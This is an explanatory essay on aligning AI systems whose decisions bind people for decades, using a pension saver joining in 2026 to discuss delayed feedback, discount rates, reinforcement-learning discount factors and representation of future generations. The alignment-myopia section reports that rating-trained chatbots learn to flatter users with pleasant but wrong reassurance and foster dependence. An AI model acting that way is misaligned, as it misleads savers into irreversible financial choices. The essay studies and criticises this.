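# Aligning AI systems whose decisions bind people decades into the future

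## Why feedback comes too late for decisions that bind for decades

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as their developers, their users and the people affected by their results would want. Most current alignment methods rely on feedback. A system produces something, a person or another program scores it, and the developer adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. This works best when the score comes quickly. A pension fund that uses an AI system to decide how to invest a 25-year-old's savings will not learn how the decision turned out until the 2060s, decades after the model that made it has gone out of service.

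Flood defences, forestry and long-term public borrowing raise the same problem. Pensions show it most clearly because their results are measured in pounds and because schemes have always had to make decisions for people who will outlive the decision-makers.

### How feedback-based training works

Feedback-based training adjusts a model by rewarding outputs that people, other models or measured results score well. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually go through a version called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that raters compare candidate responses and say which they prefer, and training then makes responses like the preferred ones more likely. Before that training, developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices, so that it can score far more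 outputs than any group of people could read. Anderson and colleagues grant that the method works well where a rater can judge success on the spot, for instance whether an answer followed instructions or the code ran.

Reinforcement learning also covers longer chains of action, where the reward may arrive well after the step that earned it. A chess program may receive a single reward, for winning, after sixty moves. Working out which of the sixty deserve the credit is the credit-assignment problem. One common solution runs as follows:

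1. For each action, add up all the rewards that came after it. Call the total G. (Later rewards usually count for less, through a discount factor, whose choice is an ethical matter once the later rewards belong to other people.)
2. Subtract b, the total that the program would normally expect from that position.
3. Make the action more probable if G − b is positive and less probable if it is negative, by an amount that grows with the difference.

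The program learns very little from a single game, since it can blunder and still win. Over millions of games, blunders occur more often in losses, so their average score falls. Other algorithms estimate how good each position is and adjust each estimate towards the one that follows it, so the final result affects the estimates for earlier positions one step at a time. Both approaches need a great many finished games, but a pension scheme that invests for a new recruit takes forty years to produce one final result.

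Outcome-based feedback rewards a model according to what happened after its decision, so it comes too late when decisions bind for decades. The main alternative, process-based feedback, has an evaluator score a decision and its reasons before anyone knows the result. Anderson and colleagues point out that as horizons grow, outcome feedback tends to become sparse and noisy, and training tends to improve the model on whatever signal is plentiful instead. A developer who does nothing about the missing outcomes therefore still ends up with a trained model, but it has learned to do well on something other than those outcomes.

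### What makes a decision binding

A binding decision is one that people must live with for decades because reversing it is impossible, unlawful or costly. Nobody can go back and invest the pension contributions of 2026 differently. British law generally stops a scheme from cutting pensions that members have already earned unless those members consent. A fund that has committed money to a toll road for twenty years can usually leave early only by selling at a discount.

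Feedback on decisions that bind people for decades has three problems: the results come late, nobody can trace them to one decision, and some of the people affected cannot yet give any feedback. Each problem can occur without the others and needs its own remedy, so grouping them as "long-termism" or "uncertainty" obscures the differences.

For a thirty-year loan to a government, the main problem with feedback is delay. The lender waits a long time to learn whether the borrower repaid, but the result is then hard to dispute. An earlier indicator, such as the borrower's credit rating, might shorten the wait.

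Tracing a result to its cause can be hard even when the result is immediate. A fund's managers know last month's return within days, but they still cannot tell how much of it came from a good decision and how much from favourable markets. The problem gets worse over a career. A worker's income in 2066 will depend not only on the original decision but also on markets, inflation, tax rules, charges, the number of years in work, and later decisions by other trustees and models. Faster data would not separate these causes, but a comparison with what would otherwise have happened might.

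Some of the people affected cannot give feedback, however well outcomes are measured, because they have not been born yet. Someone who joins the scheme at 25 in 2055 will be born in 2030, and may help to pay for a shortfall created by a decision in 2026. Feedback-based training needs someone to give the score. Raters alive today can score on that person's behalf, but the model then learns how much the raters care about strangers rather than what that person would have wanted.

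The same delay also affects the overseer, meaning the person, institution or model that judges an AI system's decisions and can correct them. Over forty years, a scheme will replace its trustees many times and its software even more often, so the overseer who sees the result of a decision will probably not be the one who approved it.

### A worker who joins in 2026

Who bears a bad result depends on the kind of pension scheme. A defined benefit scheme promises an income by formula, typically a fraction of salary for each year of service. If the scheme's funding ratio (its assets divided by the present value of what it owes) falls too low, the employer has to pay in more. A defined contribution scheme promises no particular income, and each member builds up a pot of savings and bears the investment risk. Collective schemes pool members' money and aim to pay an income for life, but they can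 raise or lower that income as the fund's finances change, so gains and losses pass between cohorts (groups of people who were born or joined in the same period).

Take a worker who joins a defined contribution scheme at 25 in 2026, pays in £3,000 at the end of each year in today's money, and retires in 2066. If the fund earns a yearly return of r after inflation, the final pot is

£3,000 × ((1 + r)⁴⁰ − 1) / r.

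This comes to about £285,000 at 4% and about £226,000 at 3%. The worker pays in £120,000 either way, but a difference of one percentage point, well within the range over which competent forecasters disagree, shrinks the pot by a fifth. Every other member of the same age in the fund also loses a fifth.

### How long it takes to see a one-point error

Suppose that an AI system chose the portfolio in the belief that it would earn 4%, that the true long-run average is 3%, and that the trustees decide to wait and let the returns settle the question. Returns jump about from year to year. The usual measure of this is volatility, the standard deviation of yearly returns, and 15% is a reasonable figure for a fund that mostly holds shares. If the years are independent of one another, the average over T years has a standard error of

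volatility / √T.

A common convention is to take a gap seriously once it reaches two standard errors. A one-point gap reaches that threshold when 1 = 2 × 15 / √T, so √T = 30 and T = 900 years.

With forty years of returns, the standard error of the average annual return is about 2.4 percentage points. An average anywhere from just below zero to nearly 9% would be consistent with the original forecast of 4%, so the worker could retire with a much smaller pot than forecast and the trustees would still have no statistical evidence that the model was wrong. More frequent data does not help, because the precision of an average return depends on how many years the data covers, not on how often returns are measured. Adding members does not help either, because everyone in the fund lives through the same market history.

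It helps a great deal if the trustees compare the fund with another that has similar investments, because most of the market's movement then cancels out. The standard deviation of the yearly difference between the two funds is called tracking error. If it is 3%, the same calculation gives √T = 6, so T = 36 years.

| Size of the error in yearly return | Years to detect it from the fund's own returns (15% volatility) | Years to detect it against a comparison fund (3% tracking error) |
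|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 3,600 | 144 |
| 1 point | 900 | 36 |
| 2 points | 225 | 9 |
| 3 points | 100 | 4 |

These figures are optimistic, because when the true gap is exactly two standard errors, chance alone will push the measured gap below the threshold about half the time. Trustees who want an 80% chance of catching a one-point error need about 1,800 years of the fund's own returns, or 73 years of returns compared with the other fund's. The comparison also misses errors that both funds share, since these don't change the difference between them. Funds might share errors if they rely on the same model or on models trained on the same data.

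Even the 36-year figure is little help to the worker, who will be 61 by then. If the trustees find the error that year, 2062, and immediately move the fund to a portfolio that actually earns 4%, the pot at retirement will be about £235,000, and the correction will have recovered about £9,000 of a £59,000 loss.

An extra charge of 1% a year does about as much damage as a one-point shortfall in returns, but anyone can see it in the fee schedule on the first day. The long wait applies to whatever can be learned only from returns, which unfortunately includes most of what an investment model is meant to do.

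### What AI does in pension schemes in 2026

Nearly everyone in the British pensions industry now uses AI for something. *AI usage is now universal across the pensions industry* (Actuarial Post, 2026) reports a survey by the Society of Pension Professionals, a trade body, in which 100% of responding members used AI, up from 87% a year earlier. The report does not give the number of respondents, and people who answer a survey about AI may well be keener on it than others. The consultancy Aon has a firmer figure from its survey of 61 UK defined benefit schemes, 76% of which reported some use of AI by trustees. *The Pensions Regulator takes on artificial intelligence with its own* (Tapper, 2026) repeats this figure from the regulator's announcement.

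Most of this use is administrative. The Pensions Regulator's *AI plan* (2026) lists fraud detection, automation of routine tasks and personalised answers to members' questions about retirement. The regulator expects faster processing to follow, such as instant transfer calculations. Fiduciary managers, the firms to which trustees delegate much of their investment work, use AI in similar ways. Urquhart reports in *Fiduciary managers using AI in limited ways, Isio says* that the consultancy Isio surveyed 13 of them and found 85% using AI, but only to automate lower-risk operational tasks.

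AI use falls as the work gets closer to the final investment decision. InvestmentNews' *Most asset managers are using AI* (2026) covers a survey of 131 asset managers that the consultancy Mercer carried out in February and March 2026. Of these, 55% had built AI into at least one strategy's investment process and another 27% were running pilots, but only 5%, or around half a dozen firms, used it for autonomous or semi-autonomous decisions on investment recommendations or trades. In NEPC's *The State of AI in Institutional Investing*, another survey of asset managers, no firm relied on AI for final investment decisions. Asset owners, which include pension funds, look more cautious still. In *Special theme* (2026), a survey of their chief investment officers by the trade site Top1000funds, 57% appear to have had no current use for AI in portfolio management, though the site gives no sample size.

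So very few schemes seem to have handed a binding decision to an AI system outright, but the line between assisting with a decision and making it is less clear than the percentages suggest. Mercer's respondents most often used AI early in the process, to generate ideas and to research and process data. If a model rejects fifty portfolios and a committee chooses among the remaining five, the committee makes the final decision, but the model has had a large influence on it. Addleshaw Goddard's *Pensions Regulator AI plan* (2026) warns that trustees may not know about every use of AI in their scheme, and that current contracts with service providers may barely mention it, although trustees remain legally accountable for whatever they delegate. The regulator followed its plan in October with guidance for trustees, which Professional Pensions' *TPR publishes guidance for schemes on how to use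 AI* (2026) reports as seven principles. Among Mercer's managers, 24% named system-level risks, such as many firms herding into the same positions, as one of the biggest blind spots in existing regulation. Herding also stops a comparison fund from revealing errors.

AI systems can also help bind people by advising them. A chatbot that explains retirement options makes no decision itself, but a member who acts on the explanation may give up a guaranteed income for a lump sum, and can rarely undo it. The Pensions Regulator cites a survey by Lloyds Banking Group in which almost 40% of UK adults had used AI in the past year for future financial planning, and 23% of those aged 25 to 34, the age group of the worker in the running case, trusted AI-generated financial advice more than traditional sources. General-purpose AI tools are unregulated, unlike authorised advisers, and the regulator notes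 that with pensions the effects may take longer to appear and can compound in the meantime. For the next few years, advice will probably be the most common way an AI system helps to bind somebody for decades.

### The charge of alignment myopia

Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that training has rewarded AI systems for immediate satisfaction, which matters if these systems are going to advise on such choices. Current methods rely on conversational ratings, pairwise comparisons and similar signals. This approach depends on the assumption that an answer people like now will also be good for them, and for everyone else, years later. The paper, mostly by researchers at Google, calls this narrow focus "alignment myopia" and examines it in four areas of life (thinking, relationships, emotions, and identity and agency). In each, it finds that the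 benefit is immediate and shows up in ratings, while the possible harm, such as a fading skill or a growing dependence, builds up over repeated use and isn't captured by rating a single reply.

Denton and colleagues do not think a longer measuring period is enough by itself. Recommender systems, which choose what a social media feed displays, first optimised for clicks. Their owners later moved to "long-term value", but mostly measured it as retention and continued engagement, which can go up while users become worse off. Denton and colleagues also do not think written principles solve the problem. Constitutional AI, which trains a model against a set of stated rules, depends less on raters' preferences but is still generally applied to one output at a time.

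Anderson and colleagues reach a similar diagnosis but more modestly propose that providers offer at least one opt-in mode trained and evaluated for users' long-term well-being. Both papers discuss the risk of paternalism. A system that overrules what people say they want because it predicts something else will be better for them needs some authority to do so, and people disagree about what makes a good life. This is less of a concern in pensions, where trustees already have a legal duty to act in members' interests, except when those interests conflict.

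This evidence is about people who talk to chatbots, so it is unclear how much of it carries over to a pension fund. Denton and colleagues say that several of their arguments extend to other kinds of machine learning, but they focus on conversational AI. The time spans are also short. Anderson and colleagues define long-horizon outcomes as effects that appear over "days, weeks, or longer". *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes five controlled trials that followed chatbot users for between three and twelve weeks. Twelve weeks is less than a hundredth of a forty-year career. Trials of that length can establish that ratings and welfare diverge, but not how far apart they will be in 2066.

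The argument applies most directly to guidance for members. Ordinary users rate that guidance, and the pleasant answer ("you are on track") is often wrong, so the finding that flattering models score well applies almost unchanged. The argument applies much less directly to a model that picks investments. Nobody has shown that such a model flatters anyone, and if it does learn from a signal that comes too soon, the signal is more likely to be last quarter's return than a thumbs-up. The general mechanism of training on the plentiful signal in place of the missing one does carry over, and the support for it comes more from how the algorithms work than from any study of chatbot users.

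Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists who used AI, in which productivity rose early on while expertise gradually eroded. This finding may matter more to trustees than to the savers they serve. One study in one profession is weak evidence, but trustees who plan to rely on human overseers for forty years should want to know whether those overseers will still be able to do the job in year ten.

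Pension savings are much easier to measure than a chatbot user's loneliness or self-trust, but this advantage is outweighed by the difficulty of learning from experiments on pensions. Denton and colleagues say that long-run effects on chatbot users are hard to attribute to a model's behaviour, because so much else happens in a person's life. Researchers can still assign a thousand people to each of two versions of a chatbot, and the differences between individual lives will roughly average out. A pension scheme could also divide its members between two investment models, but the extra people would add almost no information, because everyone in each half would hold the same portfolio through the same markets. Detecting a one-point difference would still take about 36 years.

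## Setting how much future people count

The results of an AI system's binding decisions will arrive too late to correct the system, so somebody has to define a good result in advance. For a pension scheme, this means adding up benefits and harms to different people in different years, and any such total gives each year a weight. The weights usually come from a discount rate, the percentage by which benefits and harms count for less with each year of delay. Changing that rate by two percentage points can make a harm sixty years away count for about three times as much or a third as much.

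### The Ramsey formula

Many economists and governments build the rate from a formula that goes back to the mathematician Frank Ramsey's work on saving in 1928:

discount rate = δ + η × g

- δ is the rate of pure time preference, the markdown on later well-being simply because it is later.
- g is the yearly growth of consumption per person.
- η measures how quickly an extra pound loses its value as people get richer. If η is 1, a pound does half as much good for someone who is twice as rich. If η is 2, it does a quarter as much.

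The product η × g discounts money because later people will probably have more of it. If consumption per person grows by 1.5% a year, people in sixty years will consume about 2.4 times as much as people now. An extra pound will then do them 41% as much good as it would do someone today if η is 1, and 17% as much if η is 2. δ instead discounts the good itself.

Until October 2026 the British government's headline discount rate was 3.5%, made up of 0.5% for δ, 2% for growth (with η at 1) and 1% for catastrophic risk. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, advised the Treasury to lower it to 3%. They cut expected growth to 1.5%, raised η to 1.25 and subtracted half a point for rare economic disasters, which gives 1.875%. After comparing this with bond yields, surveys and other countries' rules, they settled on 2%, then added 1% because the benefits of an average public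 project tend to rise and fall with the economy. The University of York (2026) reports that the Chancellor confirmed the 3% rate in the Budget, and the Treasury updated its appraisal manual, *The Green Book* (2013), on 28 October.

Academic opinion covers a wider range. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) places Nicholas Stern's review of the economics of climate change, which used a discount rate of 1.4%, at one end of the best-known dispute and the economist William Nordhaus, who used a long-term rate of 4.5%, at the other. To compare these rates, suppose a decision in 2026 causes £1 million of harm in 2086. The weight of that harm in 2026 is £1 million divided by (1 + rate)⁶⁰.

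| Yearly rate | Where it comes from | What the £1 million counts for |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No discounting | £1,000,000 |
| 0.5% | The British value of δ alone | £741,000 |
| 1.4% | Stern | £434,000 |
| 2% | Median expert in Drupp and colleagues' survey | £305,000 |
| 3% | British headline rate since October 2026 | £170,000 |
| 3.5% | British headline rate before that | £127,000 |
| 4.5% | Nordhaus | £71,000 |

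The British figures are a little low, because official discount rates fall for later years. Under the old schedule, the rate dropped to 3% after year 30, which makes the harm count for £147,000. It would count for £196,000 under the schedule Freeman and Groom recommend.

The growth term is only as reliable as the forecast behind it. If the economy stagnates, the reason for discounting future money disappears, and if later people are poorer, the term turns negative and their losses should count for more than present ones. Pensions are quite likely to fail in that sort of world. Freeman and Groom make a similar allowance for public projects that are useful mainly in disasters, such as preparing for pandemics, and recommend a starting rate of 1.5% for them. A developer who trains a model on thousands of simulated futures can go further and calculate the growth term separately for each one, so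 that harm isn't discounted most heavily in the futures where it hurts people most.

### The discount rate inside the training code

The discount factor in reinforcement learning, written γ, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. If each step is a year, γ equals 1/(1 + r), where r is the annual discount rate. A common setting is 0.99, but how much this discounts each year depends on how long a step lasts.

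If the model decides once a year, a reward sixty years away keeps 0.99⁶⁰, or 55%, of its weight, which is equivalent to a yearly discount rate of about 1%, lower than Stern's. If the model decides once a month, sixty years is 720 steps, and the reward keeps only 0.99⁷²⁰, or 0.07%, of its weight. The £1 million harm then counts for about £720, and the equivalent yearly rate is 12.8%. An engineer who switches a model from yearly to monthly decisions without changing γ cuts the weight of the worker's retirement in 2066 from 67% to under 1%, and nothing in the code would show that this change affects pensions.

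*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the difference in attitude to two traditions. Economists treat the discount factor as a fact about somebody's preferences, whereas engineers often treat it as a setting to tune. The engineers do have good reasons for keeping γ below 1:

- It keeps totals finite. A reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99 and infinite when γ is 1.
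- It makes many algorithms settle down, because each round of updates shrinks the differences between rival estimates until only one answer remains.
- It reduces variance. The total reward that follows a decision in 2026 includes decades of market luck, and giving the later years less weight removes much of that noise. Unfortunately it also removes much of what the trustees care about.

Sometimes γ describes part of the problem itself. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) gives the example of a process that has probability 1 − γ of stopping at each step for reasons outside the program's control. Under that interpretation, using a monthly γ of 0.99 for pension schemes means assuming that half of them will end within six years.

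The technical need and the ethical choice can be separated without much difficulty:

1. Write the objective in calendar years, with a stated weight for each year, and have the trustees approve those weights. Build the weights into the reward. Freeman and Groom point out that any adjustment to a discount rate has an exact equivalent in the benefits themselves, so nothing is lost by doing this.
2. Choose an end date. A sum over a fixed number of years is finite even when γ is 1.
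3. If training is unstable without a lower γ, use one during training only, then compare the finished models on the approved objective. Running rival policies through the same simulated markets also cuts the noise, and does so without discounting anyone.
4. If the length of a step changes, recalculate γ. The monthly value is the yearly value to the power 1/12.

Setting an end date is also a form of discounting. A model trained on simulated ten-year episodes gives no weight to year eleven unless its objective also values what the fund holds at the end of year ten.

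Language models that give advice have no explicit discount factor γ, but researchers can infer a discount rate from their choices. *EconEvals* (2025) describes a test in which a model repeatedly chooses, on a user's behalf, between $100 now and a larger sum after a delay of up to five years. The researchers find the interest rate that best fits its answers. In a second version, they state the user's interest rate in the prompt and check whether the model's choices match it. This version would suit audits for which a rate has already been approved.

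*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports results from a standard questionnaire that offers choices between smaller sums now and larger sums later. Claude and Gemini both had a discount rate of k = 0.0016, against 0.013 for a human control group. Under the usual formula for such tests, value = amount/(1 + k × days), $100 in six months is worth about $78 now to the models and $30 to the people. The models look very patient compared with people, but they discount far more steeply than any government does. These choices concern one person's money over a few months, so it would be rash to infer the models' views about 2086 from them.

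### Whether lateness is a reason in itself

Philosophers have long objected to δ. Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that, from an impartial point of view, the value of people's happiness cannot depend on when they live. Ramsey himself thought δ should be zero. In the technical annexes to their review, Freeman and Groom quote his remark that discounting later enjoyments "arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". They also quote Robert Solow, who thought that a society deciding collectively should act as if δ were zero.

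In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that the usual reasons for discounting future effects are really about something other than time. Distant effects are often less certain, later people may be richer, money invested now will grow, and parents may owe more to their own children than to strangers. All of these can justify giving some later effects less weight, but none varies exactly with time, so Parfit wanted each counted separately. A single yearly discount rate gives the wrong weight when a reason doesn't match the passage of time, for instance when a distant payment is certain because a scheme has promised it. A rate of 5% also implies that one death next year outweighs a billion deaths in 500 years, which hardly anyone believes.

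Some defenders of a positive δ reject the impartial point of view. Kenneth Arrow held that a generation may give some priority to its own members while still having duties to later ones. Others, including Partha Dasgupta, have worried about what impartiality would demand. Suppose savings earn 4% a year and are the only source of growth, so an economy saving a share s of its income grows at 4% × s. Under Ramsey's formula, the discount rate equals the return in the best plan, so 4% = δ + η × g. If δ is 0.1% and η is 1, growth has to be 3.9%, so people must save 97.5% of their income for descendants who will be much richer.

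This is a serious objection to the combination of numbers, but a weaker one to a low δ. Raising δ to 1.5% still leaves the saving rate at 62.5%. Leaving δ where it was and raising η to 2 lowers the rate to 49%, and there is a better reason for doing so, because the descendants will need the money less. Freeman and Groom credit the philosopher Paul Kelleher with another option, which is to keep δ at zero in the calculation and check separately whether the result would require too much of people now. They doubt that institutions would carry out the separate check reliably, and recommend keeping δ at 0.5%.

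Drupp and colleagues contacted 627 economists who had published on discounting in leading journals and used 197 responses. The most common value for δ was zero, the median was 0.5% and the highest was 8%. The economists agreed more on the overall rate, and 92% would accept something between 1% and 3%. Even within that range, the present value of the £1 million harm falls from £550,000 at the lowest rate to £170,000 at the highest. When the formula was applied to the economists' own figures for δ, η and g, it gave an average rate of 3.48%, but the rate they recommended averaged 2.27%. Many mentioned uncertainty or environmental scarcity as reasons to depart from the formula. In a later survey of philosophers, which Freeman and Groom summarise, the median δ was zero.

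Trustees could reasonably conclude from this survey that any δ between zero and about 0.5% is easy to defend and that 3% would need a special argument. But the survey doesn't settle which δ they should use. Having published on discounting gives the respondents no authority over people born in 2030, who could not be surveyed in 2014.

### Market rates and falling rates

Nordhaus bases his higher rate on the returns people actually earn on investments. If money can earn 4.5% a year elsewhere, a project that returns 1.4% leaves later people with less than they could have had. This argument is correct but incomplete. A fund that sets aside £71,000 now and invests it at 4.5% would have £1 million by 2086, which could compensate the people it will harm.

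If the fund sets the money aside and it reaches those people, £71,000 is the price of compensating them. If nobody sets it aside, they suffer the full loss, however low the figure in the accounts. A market rate is therefore suitable for comparing two ways of paying for the same future benefit, but poorly suited to deciding how much the recipients matter. Actuaries use market-based rates for the first purpose when they calculate how much a fund must hold today to keep a promise in 2066. The two purposes are easy to confuse because actuaries also call these rates discount rates.

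Freeman and Groom note that asset prices may also give unborn generations less weight than a public decision-maker would want. They cite a model by the economist Frikk Nesje in which people care about other families' descendants as well as their own. In this model, if people's concern is only 10–20% stronger than one would infer from their saving, the appropriate discount rate is 20–40% lower.

Martin Weitzman offered a reason to lower the rate over time that doesn't depend on settling any of this. Suppose the right rate is either 1% or 5%, with equal probability. The weights produced by the two rates should then be averaged, rather than the rates themselves. The harm in 2086 counts for £550,000 at 1% and £54,000 at 5%, so on average it counts for £302,000, which corresponds to a rate of 2.0%. Using the average rate of 3% would give only £170,000. The equivalent rate falls from 2.8% after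 ten years to under 1.4% after 200, because the weight at 5% shrinks to almost nothing and the weight at 1% then makes up nearly all of the average. As *Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest* (2013) recounts, Weitzman concluded that the far future should be discounted at the lowest possible rate. He later fitted a gamma distribution to economists' answers about the right rate, which, as *The Weitzman Premium on the Social Cost of Carbon* (2025) explains, gives a simple formula for the decline.

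The argument holds only if the uncertainty is long-lasting. If rates fluctuate around a known average, the good and bad years cancel out and the equivalent rate barely falls. Freeman and Groom tested this on British consumption data from 1830 to 2025 and found that ordinary fluctuations were too small and brief to have much effect. Only the possibility of long periods of lower growth produced a noticeable decline, of about three-quarters of a percentage point over a century.

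*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) shows that using a fixed discount factor γ is equivalent to believing in a constant, exactly known risk of the process ending. A developer who is unsure of that risk should average over several possible values, which gives the distant future more weight. However, only a constant discount rate guarantees that a plan made today will still look best later. A model that restarts a falling schedule of discount rates every January will keep revising its plans in favour of people about to retire. Tying the schedule to calendar years prevents this, but later trustees then inherit weights they did not choose.

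### What changes when generations never end

Two results from the 1960s, by Tjalling Koopmans and Peter Diamond, are often cited as proof that equal treatment of generations is incoherent. They concern an endless future. Picture each possible future as an infinite list of numbers, one for the well-being of each generation, and suppose that someone wants to rank all such lists. Three requirements seem harmless:

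- Equal treatment: if two generations swap places, the future is neither better nor worse.
- Sensitivity: if one generation gains and no other loses, the future is better.
- Continuity: a series of equally good futures cannot gradually approach one that is clearly worse.

No ranking can satisfy equal treatment, continuity and sensitivity together. If nothing ever changes except that one generation gets a hospital, equal treatment implies that the hospital is equally good whichever generation gets it. The later the hospital comes, the longer the world matches one without it, so continuity implies that having the hospital is no better than not having it, while sensitivity implies that it is better. Diamond showed in 1965 that the conflict survives under a weaker version of continuity. Koopmans had already shown that a ranking must favour earlier generations if it meets a somewhat different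 set of conditions, including that only the delay matters and not the calendar date.

Freeman and Groom note that if δ, the rate of pure time preference, is zero, a planner in an unchanging economy would be indifferent between a hospital today and the same hospital in 1,000 years. They call a positive δ a blunt solution to this, since at 0.5% one hospital today is worth about as much as two in 140 years.

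A pension scheme avoids this conflict because it plans for a finite number of generations. With any finite number, a plain sum of well-being satisfies all three requirements, and the hospital can't be postponed for ever. A developer therefore cannot cite Koopmans or Diamond to justify a positive δ in a model that plans to 2126. The developer still has to choose the end date, and stopping at 2126 gives everyone after that a weight of zero unless the objective values what the fund passes on to them.

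Pretending that the scheme is endless would be worse. Reinforcement learning can handle endless tasks without the discount factor γ by maximising the average reward per step, but no finite period affects an average taken over endless time. A century of poor pensions would not lower that average as long as pensions eventually recovered.

### Rules other than a discounted sum

John Rawls rejected both pure time preference and maximising a total across generations. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined people choosing a rule for saving without knowing which generation they belong to. He thought they would agree that each generation should pass on a fair amount of capital until just institutions are secure, and that later generations need only preserve those institutions. A pension scheme might apply this "just savings" principle by requiring every cohort to hand on a funding ratio at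 least as high as the one it received. This rule is easy to audit, but it does not help a model choose between two policies that both comply.

A guaranteed minimum sets an income below which no cohort may fall, and lets the model maximise something else above it. Because returns are uncertain, the guarantee has to be a probability, such as meeting the minimum in 95% of simulated futures. The objective also has to include a rule for the other 5%, or a small shortfall will count the same as a disastrous one.

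Priority to the worst-off cohort means choosing the policy under which the poorest cohort does best. Rawls applied this kind of rule within a generation but not between generations, because later people can do nothing for earlier ones. If the first generation is the poorest, any saving makes the worst-off worse off, so the strict rule forbids saving. A milder version gives extra weight to poorer cohorts, as η already does. As η rises without limit, maximizing the sum approaches the strict rule.

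An example with invented figures shows how much these rules can differ. Three cohorts of equal size retire in 2036, 2066 and 2096. A model has to choose among four policies, which give the cohorts the following yearly incomes in today's money.

| Policy | 2036 | 2066 | 2096 | Which rule picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay out early | £24,000 | £17,000 | £11,000 | Total income discounted at 3.5% |
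| Keep level | £17,000 | £17,000 | £17,000 | Best result for the worst-off cohort |
| Build up fast | £12,000 | £20,000 | £30,000 | Total income, undiscounted |
| Build up slowly | £15,000 | £19,000 | £24,000 | Minimum of £14,000, then highest total |

The discounted choice also misuses Ramsey's formula. Most of the 3.5% came from the assumption that later people would be richer, but under the early payout they are poorer. Calculating each cohort's well-being directly from its income, with δ at 0.5% and η at 1, puts slow building-up first and drops the early payout to third. Freeman and Groom recommend this kind of explicit welfare calculation for the largest and longest public projects.

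They also recommend that projects spanning generations report their undiscounted benefits and costs over time, so that people can discuss fairness separately. An AI system would then show trustees a table like the one above for every policy it proposes, before anyone sees a single overall score. A minimum for each cohort plus a welfare sum with a low δ looks like the most workable objective for a pension scheme, mainly because trustees can understand and dispute each part of it. How a fund divides an actual loss between cohorts is a separate question.

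### Nobody unborn rates an answer

Learning the weights from people during training does not avoid this argument when many of those affected are too young to rate the model's outputs or not yet born. Suppose a scheme enrolls an equal number of 25-year-olds every year from 2026 to 2085. Of those sixty cohorts, eight are adults in 2026, seventeen are children, and thirty-five, or 58%, will be born in 2026 or later. The people who rate the model's outputs in 2026 will either belong to the eight adult cohorts or be older than everyone in the scheme.

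*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) covers many ways to combine the ratings of people who disagree. One of them, MaxMin-RLHF, trains a model to serve the group of raters that it currently serves worst. This can protect a minority who gave a few ratings, but it can't protect a group that gave none, because that group doesn't appear in the data. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) argues more generally that voting and similar procedures seem unable to settle who should be counted.

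Inferring the discount rate from people's behaviour works no better. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains that when a program infers people's goals from what they do, the developer must either assume a discount rate or fit one to the data. People also discount inconsistently, so a fitted rate may reflect the method more than their values. Even a perfect fit would describe only how members trade off their own present against their own future.

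The wording of a question affects the discount rates raters give on behalf of later people. Freeman and Groom report that studies asking about public benefits for different generations tend to find rates near 1% or lower, well below those for private money, but one recent study of this type found a pure time preference of about 4%. Asking a language model to play a person born in 2030 does not supply a future person's view, because all its training text was written by people alive before then.

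The weights on later cohorts should come from an explicit rule that someone has approved. Ratings should be used only for questions that raters can answer, such as whether an explanation is clear.

### Institutions that represent future people

*Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest* observes that "the future has no vote", and a few governments have tried to give future people a representative.

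Wales has gone further than most countries in making public bodies consider future people. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires public bodies, including councils and the Welsh Government, to set well-being objectives and take account of the long term when they pursue them. It also created a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review how a body is doing this and make recommendations, but cannot veto decisions or impose fines. The body must take all reasonable steps to follow a recommendation unless it has a good reason not to or decides on another way of meeting its objectives, and it must publish its response.

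The European Union's version is newer and softer. The Commission's *Commission presents first ever Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness* (2026) reports that it adopted a strategy on 5 March 2026 to give long-term thinking more weight in policy. Euronews' *European Commission presents intergenerational fairness strategy* (2026) describes the strategy as non-binding. The European Youth Portal counts 15 key actions, and Creatives Unite's *From Boomers to Zoomers* (2026) reports that the tools include training materials for officials and an index of how well countries protect future generations. The portal also notes that Glenn Micallef is the first EU commissioner with intergenerational fairness in the job title, alongside youth, culture and sport. JESC, a Jesuit organisation that helped lead the campaign for such a commissioner, calls the strategy "a cautious first step" in *Intergenerational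 Fairness Strategy*.

Much of the strategy concerns young people, who are a different constituency from the unborn. *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Mînzatu and Commissioner Micallef* mentions a chair for "those not yet born, or those too young to speak for themselves", and presents a "youth check" on new policies. A 20-year-old in 2026 can vote, answer a consultation and rate a chatbot. They may also have interests directly opposed to those of someone who joins the same pension scheme in 2055, for example over how much of a surplus to pay out before then.

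Representatives of future people also stay in office only as long as present people allow it. In 2001, Israel's parliament appointed a commissioner for future generations with the right to comment on bills, then let the post lapse after one term.

None of these bodies was set up to examine an AI system's objective, but a pension scheme could adopt the Welsh arrangement at little cost. It would name someone to speak for cohorts that have not yet joined. Before the trustees approved the model, the scheme would give that person the year-by-year weights, γ, the step length, the end date and the undiscounted results for each cohort. The trustees would still make the final decision, but would have to answer any objection in writing.

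## Dividing gains and losses between generations in a pension fund

Once trustees have approved a weight for each cohort, they still need a rule for who pays when the fund loses money. Members rarely vote on this in the year of the loss. Formulas for contributions, benefit increases and reserves determine who pays, so an AI system that adjusts those formulas moves money between cohorts even if it never places a trade.

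### The levers and who pays

| Lever | Its use after a loss | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | Raise them | The employer and current workers |
| Benefit increases | Reduce or skip them | Pensioners at once, and workers when they retire |
| Asset mix | Hold more shares and hope for a recovery | Whoever has to absorb the next loss |
| Buffer (assets beyond what the fund owes) | Run it down | Later members, who would have inherited it |

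The type of pension determines which options are available. A defined benefit scheme can call on the employer for higher contributions as long as the employer stays solvent. A defined contribution scheme can adjust only the asset mix, while a collective scheme can also change benefit increases and draw on a buffer.

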